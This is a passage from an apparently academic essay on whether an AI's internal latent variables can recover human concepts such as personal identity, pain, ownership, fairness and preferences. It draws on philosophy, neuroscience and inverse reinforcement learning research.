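The evidence for a person is more varied than the evidence for a chair. It includes cells, a face, memories, official records and other people's beliefs. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, including two pairs of identical twins, and keeps every patient's genome on file. A nurse brings a blood sample and a name tag from a patient picked at random. One tag in a hundred has another patient's name on it.

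There are nearly 10 bits of uncertainty about who the patient is. The blood sample alone reduces this to 0.004 bits, and the tag alone reduces it to 0.18 bits. If tag errors are independent of the patients' genomes, "which patient" also mediates between the sample and the tag, so it is a good approximate natural latent. The 0.004 bits is an average over 996 patients whom the sample identifies with certainty and four twins, for each of whom it leaves one bit of uncertainty.

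Extra records help only if they don't all share the same mistake. A forger can use a false birth certificate to get a passport, a bank account and a job, and all the resulting paperwork will be consistent. The latent that explains this paperwork is what is written on the birth certificate, which usually matches the bearer's identity but doesn't in this case. Strasberg gives a quantum example in which each part of the surroundings nearly always records an event correctly, but when one part is wrong they all are, so reading a hundred parts is no better than reading one.

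Different kinds of evidence also pick out different latents.

| What one compares | Shared latent | How it can come apart from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Cells from one body | A genome | An identical twin has the same one |
| A face and fingerprints on different days | A body | It can outlive all the person's memories |
| Memories reported on different days | A psychological history | Someone else could acquire the same memories |
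| Records and other people's beliefs | A public history under one name | An impostor can take it over, and it outlasts death |

In ordinary life the last three nearly always occur together, so people don't need to decide which of them "the same person" refers to.

A philosopher might object that all of this is only evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* distinguishes how we find out who someone is from what it takes for that person to keep existing. A court may rightly identify you by your fingerprints, but having those fingerprints isn't what makes someone you. You could survive losing your fingers, and somebody else could have identical prints.

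The objection is right that the conditions can show that a latent is available from the evidence, but not that continuing to exist consists in keeping it. Philosophers disagree about that. On psychological-continuity views, you are the future being who inherits your memories, beliefs and other mental features. On brute-physical views, you are the one with your body, or the same living organism.

In a thought experiment by Bernard Williams, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone erases Charlie's memories and replaces them with accurate memories of Guy Fawkes's life. Charlie's face and fingerprints still both identify him as Charlie, but the new memories all identify him as Fawkes, so no single answer to "who is this?" is redundant over the body and the memories.

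### Division and teleportation

Copying a person causes a different problem. Derek Parfit wrote in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* that split-brain cases drew him into philosophy. In these patients, the two cerebral hemispheres no longer communicate normally. Psychologists' tests relied on the fact that each hemisphere controls one arm and receives input from half of the visual field.

His thought experiment about division goes further. People have survived strokes that disabled one hemisphere, so it seems that a man could also survive if surgeons moved half his brain into another body and destroyed the rest. If they instead put each half into a different body, and two people woke up who both remembered his life, the original man might be the first of them, the second, both or neither. Some philosophers think there may be no definite answer.

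The man's psychological history is now easier to recover because two people can report it, but his memories no longer identify a single body. Before the operation, a friend who heard them over the telephone would have known which body was speaking, whereas afterwards the friend has 1 bit of uncertainty about it. Memory and body were isomorphic latents under the ordinary distribution, but after the copying they no longer are.

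In Parfit's teleporter case, a machine on Earth scans a traveller and destroys the body, and another machine on Mars builds an exact replica. Of the two latents, the psychological history continues but the body doesn't. In a second version, the scanner leaves the original traveller alive but about to die, and the replica offers to finish the traveller's book and look after the children. Parfit held that the traveller's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. Someone who holds a brute-physical view would say that the traveller is simply going to die.

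Suppose the traveller asks an AI to make sure they survive. On every ordinary day of the traveller's life, their body and their psychological history have continued together. The AI can recover both latents perfectly and still have no basis for deciding whether to use the teleporter. As with the diamond and the camera, more examples from ordinary days wouldn't help it choose.

One reply is that ordinary cases fix the concept well enough for most purposes. Suppose judging by the body and judging by psychological history produce different answers to "is this the same person?" in one case out of 10,000. Knowing one answer then leaves less than 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about the other. The two agree closely enough for returning a wallet or paying a pension, so an AI doing either job has no reason to ask its owner about replicas of people. The figure holds only while disagreements are rare,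 and technology that copied people would make them common.

The reply is convincing for those jobs, but medicine already has cases, such as an irreversible vegetative state, where the body stays alive after the person's mental life has ended. Some people write down in advance whether they would want doctors to keep them alive in that condition. Such a document gives an AI evidence about which latent they care about that a lifetime of ordinary days could not provide.

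## Pain, pleasure and other mental states

There are many kinds of evidence for pain, as there are for who someone is. A burn causes pain, which makes the patient wince, pull away and say that it hurts, and a scanner can detect the brain's response. On this everyday view, pain is a latent that explains four observables: the injury, the brain activity, the report and the behaviour.

Mediation would require that once you know how much pain the patient feels, knowing the stove's temperature would not help you predict what the patient says or does. This can't hold exactly, because a spinal reflex starts to pull the hand away before the patient feels anything. Strong redundancy would require that a doctor could determine the pain from any one of the four observables (the burn, the scan, the words or the wince). Weak redundancy would require only that any three of them together be enough.

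Suppose an AI has a complete model of the patient's nervous system that tracks every neuron but has no variable labelled "pain". The burn affects the patient's report only through the nervous system, so the neural state mediates between them. By Theorem 1, the neural state must determine anything that can be determined from the burn alone and also from the report alone. This includes pain if pain is redundant over the burn and the report. Otherwise, the theorem doesn't guarantee that pain is recoverable from the neurons. The neural state may still determine pain, and it will if pain is a state of the nervous system, but that premise needs its own argument.

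### Reading pain from a brain scan

Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, looked for a pattern of brain activity that predicts how much pain people report. They heated the forearms of 114 healthy volunteers across four studies during functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain. They used data from the first study to weight each small region of the brain so that the weighted sum of activity came close to the person's pain rating. When they tested the weights on people whose data they had not used to set them, the predictions correlated 0.74 with the ratings and missed by about one point on a nine-point scale.

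They then applied the same weights to 33 new people in a different scanner. Averaged over many trials, the signature distinguished heat that people called painful from heat they called warm, with 93% sensitivity and 93% specificity. If half the cases are painful, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the person would say "painful". Knowing the signature's result reduces this to 0.37 bits, and knowing the report reduces it to zero. An AI whose latents mediate between scan and report can therefore lack at most 0.37 bits of this information.

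Another test used 40 people who still felt rejected after a recent breakup. Looking at a photograph of an ex-partner activates many of the same brain regions as painful heat. With the threshold from the first study, the signature detected 85% of the heat cases but also classified 27% of the photograph cases as pain, which leaves 0.74 bits of uncertainty about which one occurred. When Wager and colleagues compared the two conditions within each person, heat produced the stronger response 95% of the time, so much of the error comes from differences between people.

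Pain is much harder to predict at a single moment than on average. *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* reports that this signature and a second one together explain 25.7% of the variance in single-trial ratings, and 89.4% after averaging over 25 trials with similar ratings. Grouping helped in the same way with Carol's coin flips, but here it recovers an average, which doesn't tell a nurse how much the patient hurts now.

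The signature may also respond to things other than pain. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* warns that sounds and touches as attention-grabbing as a painful stimulus produce very similar brain responses. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* reports that the signature identified pain across 18 studies with 73% sensitivity and 92% specificity. But the painless studies in that comparison involved negative emotions or demanding mental tasks, so they don't fully test whether the signature can distinguish pain from equally attention-grabbing sounds and touches.

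### One person's pain and another's

In *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that people's average pain ratings for laser pulses of identical energy ranged from 0.8 to 9.9 on a ten-point scale. Using six fMRI datasets with 1,046 people in total, they built a model to predict individual sensitivity. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at between 0.20 and 0.56, and even the highest correlation accounts for only about 31% of the variance.

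Measurements of the brain's electrical activity were less encouraging. In *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals*, Tiemann, Bott and colleagues (2026) gave 161 people brief painful laser pulses in two sessions about four weeks apart. A formula based on six features of the electrical response explained 14–17% of the differences between people's average pain ratings. The same formula worked for those people in the other session, but it explained almost none of the differences in a separate group of 111 people.

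The features explained only about 8% of the trial-to-trial variation within one person, but that relationship held in both groups. An AI could therefore learn from one group of patients what worsening pain looks like in a person, and apply this to the next group. But if it learned from the first group how to rank patients by their pain, its rankings in the second might be useless.

### Relief from a placebo

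A real painkiller lowers the signature's response to painful heat. Wager and colleagues gave 21 people the opioid remifentanil, and the response was weaker than before the drug in 76% of them. A placebo lowers people's pain ratings but hardly changes the signature response. *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature* (2018) pooled data on 603 people from 20 studies and found that placebos reduced pain ratings by 0.66 standard deviations and the signature response by 0.08. Among people whose ratings responded to the placebo, the signature response fell by 0.22.

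In *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024) studied the placebo effect in 392 people. They put the same inactive cream on two patches of each person's skin and said that one patch had received a painkiller called Prodicaine. To make this convincing, they secretly used less heat on that patch during training. In the scanner the heat was equal, yet pain ratings averaged 0.129 on the "treated" patch and 0.183 on the other, where 1 is the worst pain imaginable. The relief extended to pressure pain, which the training had not included. The signature did not fall, and the data were 23 times as likely if the placebo had no effect on it as if it had one.

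One explanation is that the cream changed what people said but not what they felt. The other is that it changed what they felt without changing nociception, the nervous system's processing of signals about harmful stimuli, which the signature mainly tracks. A second signature, which covers other contributions to pain, did fall. That fits the second explanation but doesn't establish it. Researchers trained the second signature to predict ratings, so it may track anything that makes people report less pain.

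In *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned versus verbally induced placebo*, Spisak, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 16 studies with 409 people. People who got more relief tended to have lower signature responses, and this tendency was stronger where experimenters had added conditioning to verbal suggestion. Nociception and ratings are therefore not completely separate, even though the average effect on the signature is tiny.

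When only the heat varies, nociception and rated pain rise and fall together, so an AI trained on data about burns would have little reason to distinguish them. But a patient who asks the AI for relief probably cares about how much pain they feel, and would welcome a treatment that reduced the pain without changing nociception.

### Pain that doesn't bother the patient

In 1928 Schilder and Stengel described a woman who could tell sharp objects from blunt ones all over her body but hardly reacted when someone pricked, struck or pinched her. Neurologists call the condition pain asymbolia, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases. *Pain suffering and the self* describes six later patients who recognised pain but didn't withdraw from it or show normal distress. Five of them didn't react to verbal threats either, and the patients seemed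 unable to learn to protect themselves.

These patients say they are in pain but don't behave as if they are, so no single level of pain can be read from both their words and their behaviour. Healthy people rarely show such a split. For the typical participant in Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues' experiment, ratings of pain intensity and unpleasantness had a correlation of 0.956. This suggests that the sensation and the suffering are almost isomorphic latents under ordinary conditions, though not in asymbolia.

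The evidence on what causes asymbolia is weak. Neurologists have blamed damage to the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain, but *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that the six patients' injuries often extended beyond the insula and that no later study has reproduced the finding. The paper's own patient had lost much of the insula on both sides, along with parts of two other regions involved in emotion, and still found pain distressing. This casts doubt on whether insula damage causes asymbolia, but not on the behaviour that doctors observed.

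A milder version of the split occurs in healthy people. In *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain*, researchers heated volunteers' skin and found that existing brain signatures couldn't predict their facial expressions. They derived a separate signature for facial expression, which overlapped little or not at all with the others. Grimaces and pain ratings therefore seem to depend on partly different processes, even when the same heat causes both.

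Measures of emotion also agree better when they track people's feelings over short periods than when they compare one person with another. Brain signatures for negative emotions predict what people say they feel during an experiment, even in new participants. *The functional neurobiology of dispositions towards negative emotions* notes that researchers have rarely used these signatures to explain lasting differences between people, and that a pooled comparison of patients with healthy controls found no difference. Neither a smile nor a choice is enough to tell how much pleasure someone feels, because people smile out of politeness and a smoker can crave a cigarette without enjoying it.

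### Symptoms that cause one another

Psychologists who design questionnaires use a version of mediation called local independence. In the usual model of depression, a hidden condition causes insomnia, fatigue and low mood, and the symptoms are independent once its severity is known. *Psychiatric comorbidity* explains that the symptoms in such a model do not cause one another.

Clinicians often see one symptom cause another, as when someone who can't sleep is tired. *Bridging Perspectives* traces this criticism to the psychologist Denny Borsboom, who argued that the diagnostic criteria often describe direct links between symptoms. In the rival network theory, insomnia causes fatigue, fatigue worsens mood, and no hidden condition causes them all. Jones, Heeren and McNally (2017), in *Commentary: A network theory of mental disorders*, describe the symptoms as parts of the disorder, whereas the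 older view treats them as its effects.

Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2011), in *The Small World of Psychopathology*, built a network from the overlapping symptom lists in DSM-IV, a psychiatric diagnostic manual. Half of the symptoms formed one connected group, and disorders close together in the network occurred more often in the same patients. Simulations of major depression and generalised anxiety also reproduced population statistics for both. But the links came from a manual, so they don't show that one symptom causes another. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* raises the related worry that the theory's supporters justify its causal links by saying they make sense.

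We can't tell which theory is right just by observing two symptoms. Suppose half the people at a clinic have insomnia, and that fatigue affects 80% of them and 20% of the rest. A network theorist says that insomnia causes the fatigue. Someone else says that half the people have a hidden depression, and that each symptom independently has an 88.7% chance of being present in people with depression and absent in people without it. Both theories give the same probabilities for the two symptoms. Testing a sleeping pill could distinguish them, because curing the insomnia would reduce the fatigue only if the network theorist were right.

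If the person thinks in terms of depression and the AI uses the network, translation may fail. The AI's latent could be insomnia, which mediates perfectly between the two symptoms but leaves 0.51 bits of uncertainty about depression, out of 1 bit. Depression in this model is like the hidden coin that Wyner's measure picks out, which explains two noisy notes but can't be recovered from either.

With four or more yes-or-no symptoms, a single yes-or-no latent can no longer fit every pattern, so researchers can test the single-latent model. Adding enough values to the latent always restores local independence, but the latent is then only a copy of the data. Chronic pain may fit the network theory better than pain from a burn does, because chronic pain disturbs sleep and lost sleep makes the pain worse.

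### Different factors behind the same answers

Even if local independence holds, the answers to a questionnaire may not determine the latent variable. Factor analysis models each answer as a multiple of a hidden factor plus its own noise. Beauducel (2015), citing a 1955 paper by Louis Guttman, notes that the answers do not uniquely determine people's scores on such a factor.

Let P be the best prediction of the factor from the answers, scaled to have a variance of 1, and let ρ² be the share of the factor's variance that the answers account for. If all the variables are jointly normal, the factor is

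F = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) E

where E also has a variance of 1 and is independent of every answer. Reversing the sign of E gives another factor:

F′ = ρP − √(1 − ρ²) E

F′ has the same joint distribution with the answers as F, so it mediates between them equally well, and no analysis of the answers could distinguish F from F′. The correlation between F and F′ is ρ² − (1 − ρ²), or 2ρ² − 1. In the table, each question shares a quarter of its variance with the factor.

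| Questions | ρ² | Lowest possible correlation | Bits F and F′ then share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 27 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| 297 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.33 |

At ρ² = 0.5, two psychologists could each have a factor that explains the answers perfectly, yet someone's position on one factor would give no information about their position on the other. This is the worst case at that ρ², and it shows how much uniqueness can be lost when a latent mediates but isn't redundant. If the answers are the only link between the two factors, their correlation is ρ², which is 0.5 for the short questionnaire and 0.9 for the one with 27 questions.

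*Factor indeterminacy in generalizability theory* (1986) shows that when researchers repeat the same measurement, how indeterminate the factor is depends on how reliable the measurement is. A long enough questionnaire nearly removes the indeterminacy, because each half then predicts the factor closely, which approximately restores redundancy.

A psychologist might reasonably ignore E, since it affects none of the answers. Ignoring E is harder to accept in the case of pain, because E could include something the patient feels but never expresses.

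### Consciousness as a natural kind

Better evidence can sometimes reveal what the original evidence left out. Doctors once diagnosed hepatitis from signs such as jaundice and fever. Researchers noticed that some cases spread in outbreaks while others followed blood transfusions, and eventually found that different viruses caused the two patterns. Doctors can now test for these viruses and correct a diagnosis that was based on symptoms.

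Bayne and Shea, in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, propose studying consciousness in the same way. Researchers would start with its apparent marks, such as verbal report, deliberate control of behaviour, and learning that one stimulus predicts another, which seems easier for someone who is aware of both. They would check whether these marks appear and disappear together, then look for the mechanism responsible. Bayne and Shea call a group of properties a natural kind if they occur together more often than chance would explain, and for a single reason.

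The strongest case for Bayne and Shea's method is that it avoids the problems of two alternatives. Researchers who accept a brain measure only because it matches people's reports can never use it to show that a report is wrong, and it gives them little help with newborn babies, who can't report anything. Researchers who derive the measure from a theory of consciousness have to persuade people of the theory first, and no theory has wide support. With Bayne and Shea's method, researchers can overrule any particular mark of consciousness, including reports, without assuming a complete theory. Bayne and Shea say the method counts as "theory-light" in a classification by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Scientists validated measures of temperature the same way, and a dualist can use the method too if natural laws tie consciousness to some physical kind.

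The mechanism behind the marks would be a latent. Strong redundancy is too strict a condition, because a paralysed patient may be fully conscious and show few of the marks. Weak redundancy might hold if there are many marks. Bayne and Shea's definition doesn't require mediation, since it allows kinds whose features cause one another without a single underlying property. Network theorists describe depression this way.

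Some philosophers doubt that consciousness is one natural kind, and Bayne and Shea treat the question as open. In earlier work, Shea argued that evidence of a single kind would show that experience and cognitive access, roughly the availability of information for reasoning and report, always occur together. Evidence of two kinds would give some reason to think that one can occur without the other. But researchers have to sort episodes into conscious and unconscious before they can look for clusters. If people have experiences they can't access, researchers will classify these as unconscious, and the kind they discover may be access rather than consciousness. Other marks of consciousness could expose the mistake, as other evidence did with hepatitis, but only if they don't depend on access. Verbal report and deliberate control both depend on it.

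### How pain feels

A deeper objection to identifying pain by its causes and effects is that mediation and redundancy depend only on probabilities. If two people flinched, complained and learned from injuries in exactly the same way, but pain felt different to one of them, or felt like nothing, every test based on those observables would give the same result for both. An AI could therefore recover the latent that plays the role of pain and still have no information about the feeling.

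Functionalists reply that being in pain is just being in a state that injury causes and that in turn causes distress, avoidance and the belief that something is wrong. They hold that a person who is in such a state but feels nothing is impossible, even though we can imagine one. They add that if the feeling had no effects, it couldn't be the reason anyone says "it hurts", and what the objector says about the feeling would be no evidence for it.

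This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the feeling has no effects, but a weaker one to someone who thinks the feeling is a particular physical process in neurons. That process causes people to say "it hurts", but a different process could cause the same words in something without neurons.

Bayne and Shea leave open whether the marks of consciousness cluster because of a way of processing information, which other materials could carry out, or because of the electrical and chemical behaviour of neurons. The two occur together in humans, so human data can't show which one explains the clustering. A doctor treating a human patient doesn't need to know, but the answer determines whether a computer that processed information in the same way could be in pain.

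## Money, marriage and other concepts that depend on a community

A twenty-dollar bill is money only because people treat it as money, whereas the shape of a chair and the pain of a burn don't depend on what other people think. An AI could model every atom of the bill's paper and ink and still lack the concept of money, unless its model also covered the people who use the bill. Philosophers disagree about which facts about those people make the bill money.

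### What makes it money

The philosopher David Lewis explained conventions in terms of behaviour and expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his 1969 definition, under which a convention is a regularity that solves a recurring coordination problem, such as driving on the right. Everyone follows it, expects others to follow it, and wants each person to follow it if everyone else does. Another regularity, such as driving on the left, would also have solved the problem, and all of this is common knowledge.

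Searle (2006) argues in *Social Ontology* that concepts such as money depend on collective acceptance. A knife cuts because of its shape, whereas a banknote works as money only because people accept that it has a certain status. Searle adds that facts about this status are still objective in one sense, because anyone who mistakes a twenty for a fifty is wrong. People's attitudes also exist regardless of what anyone else thinks about them, so a more detailed model can include them.

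In *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, Hindriks and Guala (2014) describe institutions as rules in equilibrium, meaning patterns of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning alone, that depend on a shared signal, and that people themselves represent as rules. In their main example, two people want the same plot of land. If both use it, they fight and get 0 each. If one uses it, that person gets 2 and the other gets 1, and if neither does, both get 1. If each tosses their own coin to decide, they average 1 each. If only the first to arrive uses the plot, and each arrives first half the time, they average 1.5 each.

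"Who arrived first" is an exact natural latent over the two people's moves, since either move reveals it and the moves share no other information. The people also have a practical reason to keep it redundant, because if each independently misjudged the order 10% of the time, they would fight in 9% of their encounters and their average payoff would fall to 1.32.

Male speckled wood butterflies play much the same game over patches of sunlight, and the one already there nearly always wins. Hindriks and Guala don't count this as an institution, because the butterflies can't represent their rule or invent another. People use the word "owner" as shorthand for the rule. They can restate "whoever occupies land first may use it" as "whoever occupies it first owns it" and "the owner may use it". Dropping the word doesn't change anyone's behaviour, so an AI could predict that behaviour perfectly without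 a variable labelled "owner".

Lewis's definition fits ownership less well. The economist Robert Sugden pointed out that someone in possession of a thing wants others to give way, but when others are in possession, that person doesn't want them to stand their ground.

### Who owns the plot

Real ownership leaves more evidence than two people's moves. Suppose any of a village's 16 households might own a plot. The land registry, the tax roll and the neighbours each name a household, and one household claims the plot. Each of these four sources is right 99% of the time. Their mistakes are independent and equally likely to point to any other household.

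The uncertainty about the owner is 4 bits, and any one source reduces it to 0.12 bits. The registry's page numbers, the dates of tax payments and the neighbours' stories are roughly independent of one another once the owner is known. Ownership is therefore a good approximate natural latent, and an AI whose latents mediate between any two of the sources can lack at most 0.24 of the 4 bits. This holds even if the AI's latents describe only ink and neurons. Ownership can be recovered even though it depends on minds, as long as the model includes those minds.

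However, the plot's size appears in the registry and also affects the tax bill, so the person and the AI have to treat it as known background, like the chair's temperature. If the tax office copies names from the registry, the latent the two records share is only the registered owner, as with the forger's paperwork. Barry Smith made a similar distinction about money in his published exchange with Searle, objecting that a blip on a bank's computer disk records money but isn't money itself. In some legal systems, though, registration itself makes someone the owner.

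The latent for the owner can't be recovered if the observables come from the land alone. Soil samples from two corners of the plot reflect the same geology, but they leave all 4 bits of uncertainty about the owner. Visitors who watched the plot for a week would agree on who ploughs it, but that person might be a tenant. An AI that learned only from their notes would have a latent for the farmer but not for the owner.

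Disputes are harder because the community's evidence conflicts. Suppose that for 2% of plots the registry lists one household, the neighbours name another, and each is equally likely to win in court. These disputes add an average of only 0.02 bits of uncertainty per plot, but the uncertainty about each disputed plot is one full bit. People most need an AI's help with these plots, because the owners of the others are already clear.

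If ownership consists in collective acceptance and the village is evenly split, there may be no owner for the AI to find. A lawyer could reply that the villagers also accept the courts and their rules, which may already determine an owner whom half the village rejects. This reply is good where the rules are clear, but it changes the observables from neighbours' opinions to statutes and deeds.

Law and practice can reveal different latents even without a dispute. Hindriks and Guala describe American highways with a legal limit of 65 miles per hour where the police tolerate speeds up to about 75. Someone who tells a self-driving car to "keep to the limit" could mean either speed.

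### Many communities, many rules

The requirements for counting as money or as married vary between communities. Squirrel pelts were money in medieval Finland, and countries set different minimum ages for marriage. An AI trained on data from many communities therefore needs a latent for each community's version of the concept, plus a variable for which community applies.

Suppose that in half of a region's villages, whoever arrives first uses the land, while in the other half a newcomer always takes over. Within any village, the order of arrival determines who uses a plot, so arrival and use share 1 bit of information. If an engineer pools the data and drops the village names, arrival and use share no information. A constant then mediates perfectly between them, and the AI does not need to represent ownership. Advice based on the pooled data would be to use a plot half the time. Two people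 who followed it independently would fight in a quarter of their encounters and get an average payoff of 1, instead of the 1.5 they would get by following their village's rule.

With a 90–10 split between the rules, the pooled data share 0.53 bits. The AI would then learn a concept of ownership, but it would be wrong about every plot in the minority villages.

An AI that groups plots by village won't make this mistake if its latents mediate between the plots in each village. Any large batch of plots from one village reveals the local rule, so the rule is a redund over two such batches and the AI's latents must determine it. Even if a tenth of plots break the rule and both rules were equally likely beforehand, three plots that fit one rule put the odds at 729 to 1 in its favour. The theorem about mixtures also supports grouping plots by village, because a latent that stays natural under any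 weighting of the villages must be natural in each one.

The AI still has to work out which community applies to a question, and sometimes several do. For example, a couple may have married at an age that their home country allows but their new country doesn't. They would count as married at a family gathering at home, but perhaps not at the new country's immigration office.

### How well words match across languages

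Translation dictionaries make concepts look more uniform than they are. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 meanings across 781 pairs drawn from 41 languages. They used word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, which are lists of numbers that summarise the contexts in which a word appears. For each word, they translated the 100 closest words in its language and checked whether the translations were similarly close to that word's translation in the other language. The score for each meaning is a correlation, averaged over both directions and all the language pairs.

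| Words | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Number, time and common kinship words | 0.49–0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Feather, branch | 0.12 |
| Average for English against English, from two collections of text | 0.53 |

Concrete words matched no better across languages than abstract ones. Words matched better between languages from more similar cultures, even after Thompson and colleagues controlled for geography and shared ancestry. The best matches include words for invented systems, such as calendars and counting, so a concept can depend on a community and still translate well. These words may match well because the parts of such systems can relate in only a few ways.

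These scores measure how people use words in writing, which is only indirect evidence about concepts. They correlated at only 0.33 with people's ratings of Dutch–English translations and 0.29 with their ratings of Japanese–English ones. Irregular Danish number words, such as the word for 60, which is built from three twenties, matched other languages slightly worse than regular ones did, even though they mean the same numbers as their translations.

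More recently, Lewis et al. (2023) reached a different conclusion about concreteness in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*. They studied Wikipedia in 35 languages and English-test essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages, and found that concrete meanings vary less across languages than abstract ones. As in the earlier work, differences in meaning were related to cultural distance.

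Brain scans suggest that people represent some abstract concepts similarly. In *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts*, researchers trained a classifier on the scans of all but one English speaker and used it to identify which of 28 concepts the remaining person was thinking about. It scored 0.74 on average, where 0.5 is chance. Between English and Mandarin speakers, the score was 0.80 for forgiveness but 0.49 for probability. A high score for forgiveness means that the classifier can distinguish it from the other 27 concepts, but people may still disagree about what deserves forgiveness.

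### Several versions of "penguin"

People who share a language also differ in their concepts. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half the participants judged animals and half judged politicians. Each person saw 36 pairs twice and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

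The researchers then grouped people with similar answers, using a statistical model that adds a group only if it improves the fit enough to justify it. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The chance that two randomly chosen people shared a version was 14–70% for animals and 13–33% for politicians.

They repeated the study with a different task, in which 1,000 other people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?" This gave 6 to 11 versions for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. The check is useful, although the same team ran it. Both counts could be somewhat high, because the model assumes that everyone answers with about the same consistency, so a few careless participants might look like a separate group.

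Marti and colleagues also report that two people agreed on only 50% of judgements on average, and on 33% for one concept. These can't be simple rates of agreement. On a two-way question, pairs of people from a large group agree about half the time even when the group is evenly split, so their average can't be as low as 33%.

The versions also don't show that people disagree about which birds are penguins. Most participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but were divided on whether they are graceful. The species could be a natural latent that everyone shares, even if people attach different associations to it. An AI can ignore these associations if it only has to count penguins, but it has to take them into account when choosing a "graceful" animal for somebody's logo.

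Sometimes a speaker uses a word to mean whatever the experts mean by it. *Avoiding Conflict* links differences in word knowledge to this division of linguistic labour. A homeowner who asks whether a title is valid, for example, probably wants the lawyers' concept. But ordinary usage sometimes takes precedence, as in 1893, when the US Supreme Court classed the tomato as a vegetable for tax purposes even though botanists class it as a fruit.

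### Whose concept of fairness?

When people's concepts differ, "the human latent" doesn't refer to any one variable. Theorem 1 applies to a particular person's latent, and different people's latents can each be recoverable from the same AI.

Suppose two workers share a $300 bonus after one has worked 10 hours and the other 20. Some people think a fair split is $150 each, and others think it is $100 and $200. An AI that averaged the two concepts would recommend $125 and $175. The workers might accept that as a compromise, but it isn't what either group means by "fair". Examples in which the workers put in equal hours can't show which concept a person holds, because both concepts then give an equal split.

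An AI could limit itself to judgements on which every version agrees, such as that a worker who did half the work shouldn't get nothing. That would be safe but wouldn't help in most disputes. To help with those, it needs a latent for each version and a variable for whose version applies, as with the villages. People may not realise that their version is unusual, so the AI can't rely on them to mention it. Marti and colleagues' participants typically guessed that about two-thirds of others would agree with them, even when almost nobody did.

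Moral terms raise a further problem because many people think a whole community can misapply them. Miller objects in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* that Searle's account weakens the notions of right and duty by making human rights depend on collective acceptance. Suppose a community accepts slavery, and its courts, records and citizens all agree that slaves have no right to leave. The concept "what this community treats as a right" is then highly redundant, and an AI can recover it easily. But a reformer in that community who says that slaves do have this right is using "right" to mean something else.

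The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes relativist views, such as Gilbert Harman's, on which moral truths result from social convention. On such a view, the community's latent may be all there is to recover. But a moral reformer already knows what the community accepts and thinks it is mistaken, so an AI that answered by reporting the local convention would have misunderstood the reformer's claim.

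## A person's preferences, read from behaviour

Nadia's wish for her father to recover from an illness is a fact about her, separate from the state of his health. The wish shapes many of her choices, such as which doctor she calls and how often she visits, while the evidence for his health is in his blood tests. An AI could recover one of these latents without the other. Whether its model must contain the strength of her wish depends on how much her choices reveal about it.

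### A noisy chooser

Take a simpler preference. Each working day Nadia goes home by train or by bus, and the train is an hour faster but costs $20 more. As far as an observer knows, an hour is equally likely to be worth $10 or $30 to her. She makes mistakes, and the probability that she takes the train is

P(train) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.11(w − p)))

where w is what an hour is worth to her and p is the extra fare, both in dollars. She therefore takes the train 75% of the time if w is 30 and 25% of the time if w is 10.

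Two batches of her choices from different months are independent given w if her mistakes on one day don't affect those on another, so in that case w mediates exactly. w can also be estimated more accurately from each batch as the batch grows. If an AI's latents mediate between the batches too, then by Theorem 1 the information about w that they lack is at most the sum of the two redundancy errors.

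| Choices in each batch | Bits about w that one batch leaves unknown | Most that the AI's latents can lack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1 (all of it) |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.032 | 0.064 |
| 40 | 0.0014 | 0.0028 |

With 40 choices in each batch, w is very nearly an exact natural latent. Even if an AI models Nadia's neurons and has no variable for the value of her time, its latents must contain that information if they mediate between the batches. The batches have to come from different months because two batches from one exhausting week would also share the effects of her tiredness. If w could be any amount of money, it would be a stochastic natural latent, like the bias of Carol's coin.

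Nadia's mistakes help the observer. If she never made any, she would take the train every day at a $20 fare whether an hour was worth $21 or $200 to her. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that error-free comparisons reveal only the order of a person's preferences, and that errors of this form also reveal their strength.

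That advantage depends on knowing the form of the errors. At a $20 fare, a more erratic Nadia, with w = 40 and 0.055 in place of 0.11, would also take the train 75% of the time. Raising the fare to $30 separates the two, because the original Nadia would then take the train 50% of the time and the erratic one 63%. This works only because the same formula describes both versions of her.

### Many rewards for one policy

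Nadia's fares matter only on the day, but many choices also affect what happens later. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a reward function from such choices. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a policy gives the probability that the person takes that action there.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out that many different rewards can make the same policy optimal. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because every action is then as good as any other. They suggested picking a reward that favours the observed policy over other policies as strongly as possible, but that reward may not be the person's own.

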